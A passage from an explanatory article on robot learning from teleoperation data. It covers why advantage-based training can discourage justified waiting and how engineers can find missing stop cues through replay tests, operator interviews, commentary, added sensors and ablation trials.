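It is unclear how much of this came from the takeovers. On a simpler laundry task, the same method raised output by 50% over two rounds without human corrections. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not have tried, while practice improves finer points such as speed. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) also combined practice with human interventions, on 16 two-armed robots, and averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks.

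None of these results concerns restraint, and the scoring in the box task could work against it. Each time step before completion costs one point, and a failed run costs a large penalty. A second network, the value function, estimates the remaining cost from the camera images. The training program then labels each action according to its "advantage":

$$A = \text{(reward over the next } N \text{ steps)} + V(\text{afterwards}) - V(\text{now})$$

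where $V$ is the value function's estimate, which is closer to zero when less time remains. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the program labels the action "positive". The robot later runs with that label switched on, so that it favours positive actions.

Suppose the robot waits for two seconds, or 100 steps at 50 steps a second, because a person's hand is in the box. If the cameras show the hand and the value function has learned that hands cause delays, $V$ is low while the hand is there and rises when it leaves. The rise can make up for the 100 points lost during the wait. If the robot waits for something the cameras don't show, $V$ is the same before and after, and the advantage is −100. The program will probably label the wait "negative", and training will discourage it.

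The program makes an exception for human corrections by always labeling them positive, which Amin and colleagues say is reasonable if experts always make good corrections. A supervisor's decision to wait would therefore stay in the training data as a positive example even if the data didn't show the reason for it, but so would a supervisor's impatient override of a robot that was right to wait.

### A replay test

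Engineers can test whether a log contains the cue that made an operator stop by having a second operator watch the recorded streams and mark when they would stop. If the second operator chooses the same moments as the first, the cue is probably in the recording, and the fault lies in how engineers selected the data or trained the policy. Otherwise, the cue is probably missing.

A recording of a stop also shows the machine stopping, so each clip has to end just before the original operator reacted. The stops also have to be mixed with similar clips in which the operator went on, because otherwise a reviewer who stops every time would get a perfect score. With 20 clips of each kind, a reviewer who stops in 16 of the clips where the operator stopped and 4 of the others can evidently see the reason, while one who stops in 5 of each is guessing.

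Comparing reviewers who receive different amounts of information would help locate the loss.

| Reviewer with everything the operator had | Reviewer with the full log | Reviewer with only the policy's input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds the stops | finds the stops | finds the stops | The problem is in data selection or learning |
| finds the stops | finds the stops | misses them | The cue was lost when engineers shrank images or shortened the history |
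| finds the stops | misses them | misses them | The sensors did not record the cue |
| misses them | misses them | misses them | The operator relied on outside knowledge, or the stops were arbitrary |

Filling in the left-hand column requires recording some sessions with extra equipment, such as a microphone beside the operator. If a supervisor had warned the operator that morning about a pressurised pipe, the operator's stops would go in the bottom row unless the reviewers had also received the warning.

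No published study appears to have used this test to check a teleoperation log, so it is still a proposal. It closely resembles the hazard perception part of the British driving test, which asks candidates to click when they see a danger developing in a video. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends limiting operators to the robot's view, which serves a similar purpose but has to be done during recording, so it can't help with an existing archive.

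The closest study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each participant could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new point to drive to, and then explained why. The study was designed to compare people with different levels of experience, rather than to find missing cues.

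Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often because the robot had stalled or was close to a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to solve the problem by itself. Reviewers in a replay test should therefore have about the same experience as the original operators, or a difference in judgement could be mistaken for a missing cue. The study had only five experienced participants, so it provides little evidence of how much experts differ from each other.

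Reviewers may also be more alert than someone at work, because they know that some clips contain hazards. And a person may recognise a cue that a policy cannot use, as the radiologists did with the chest X-rays.

In an early version of the HABIT dataset, operators paused the robot where it was when the human partner approached during a waste-sorting task. The trained policy still often collided with the partner, and it learned to avoid the person only after Song and colleagues instructed operators to pull the arms back. A replay test would trace this loss to learning, because the cameras filmed the person and a reviewer could easily have seen why the arm had stopped. The operators therefore needed to respond in a way that the policy could learn, and adding a sensor would have been the wrong repair.

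### Asking operators about particular stops

If the replay test suggests that a cue is missing, the operator may be able to name it. General questions such as "When do you stop?" tend to produce textbook answers. In the critical decision method, interviewers instead ask about specific incidents. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method in the 1980s after studying how fire commanders make decisions.

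The interviewer asks for an account of one difficult incident and goes back over it several times. They first establish a timeline and mark the points where the person made a decision. For each point, they ask what the person saw, heard and expected, and what else they considered. Finally, they ask what would have happened if some detail had been different, or what a beginner might have missed.

Teleoperation logs make part of this easier because they already record the timeline. An interviewer can play the approach to the loading bay, pause just before the stop, and ask, "What had you noticed by this point?" A useful follow-up is "What would have made you carry on?" If the operator says they would have carried on had they not heard the footsteps, engineers can test that explanation.

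Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses in neonatal intensive care and published the results in 1993. The nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it, but many attributed this to intuition. When asked detailed questions about particular babies, they described specific signs, such as small changes in colour and activity. Some of these signs did not appear in the medical literature of the time, and some were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. But the nurses remembered cases in which they had been right, so the interviews could not show how often the same signs had been false alarms.

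People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Similarly, an operator who gives footsteps as the reason may have reacted to a shadow, so engineers should treat the answer as a guess and check it, for instance by replaying the clip to someone else with and without the sound.

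### Commentary while the work is going on

Operators can also say what they notice as they work, which relies less on memory. Vay's trainees already call out signs and traffic lights, which let the company's researchers tell late braking from a missed sign.

Speaking takes attention, though, and people often fall silent when the work gets hard, which may be when an engineer most wants to know what they are thinking. Skilled operators may also react to a familiar cue without being able to describe it. A short note after each stop would interrupt them less. Zhu's supervisors could answer the question about lateness either right after a takeover or after all the data had been collected.

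Training the policy to predict such remarks from its sensors is safer than giving it the remarks as input. If the policy receives the words "stopping for a person" as an input, it can learn to brake when it receives them, just as a policy can learn to brake when the dashboard light is on. But nobody will say those words when the policy works alone.

*Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that a policy can learn when to give an operator's signals from recordings that include them. Operators used speech, a headset menu or a button to start ready-made routines, such as holding an exact angle or unscrewing a part. On a real robot, a policy that could start the unscrewing routine succeeded in 67% of trials, on a task where a plain policy could not work out the repeated turns from images alone. An operator could start a "wait for person" routine in the same way, but the policy would still need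 a sensor that detects the person.

### Adding the cue and testing it

Once engineers have a likely cue, they can add a sensor, a label or a rule for it. At the loading bay, the obvious sensor is a microphone on the cart. The security camera behind the partition could provide the labels, and the policy would learn to predict from the sound whether someone is there. A rule would stop the cart whenever a separate program detects footsteps. A rule is easier to inspect than a learned response and does not depend on how many stops the log contains, but someone has to decide which sounds should trigger it.

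*Training in Deployment* (2026) labels each stretch of data by whether a person or the policy was in control. A robot learning to insert a screwdriver bit made more progress with these labels than without them. The labels don't record why the person took over, but a field for the reason could go next to them.

Engineers can test whether the new cue matters with an ablation, which means removing one component and measuring what changes. They would train the policy on the same approaches with and without the sound, then run both versions with a dummy behind the partition and recorded footsteps playing, with the footsteps alone, and with neither. The dummy needs the footsteps because it makes no sound of its own. If only the version trained with sound stops for footsteps, the microphone has supplied the distinction that was missing. The quiet runs show whether that version also stops for no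 reason.

Engineers should also vary details that ought to make no difference, such as the time of day or the length of the wait. In the early HABIT recordings, the partner always pointed immediately, and the policy began to move before the gesture. When the recordings included varied delays of up to 30 seconds, the policy learned to wait up to four minutes for a gesture. This is good evidence that it was responding to the gesture rather than to elapsed time.

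The number of trials needed depends on the size of the improvement. If the old cart stops in 1 of 20 approaches with footsteps and the new one stops in 18 of 20, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Engineers would need more than 400 trials of each cart to reliably distinguish one that stops 90% of the time from one that stops 95% of the time, even though the second would fail to stop for half as many people.
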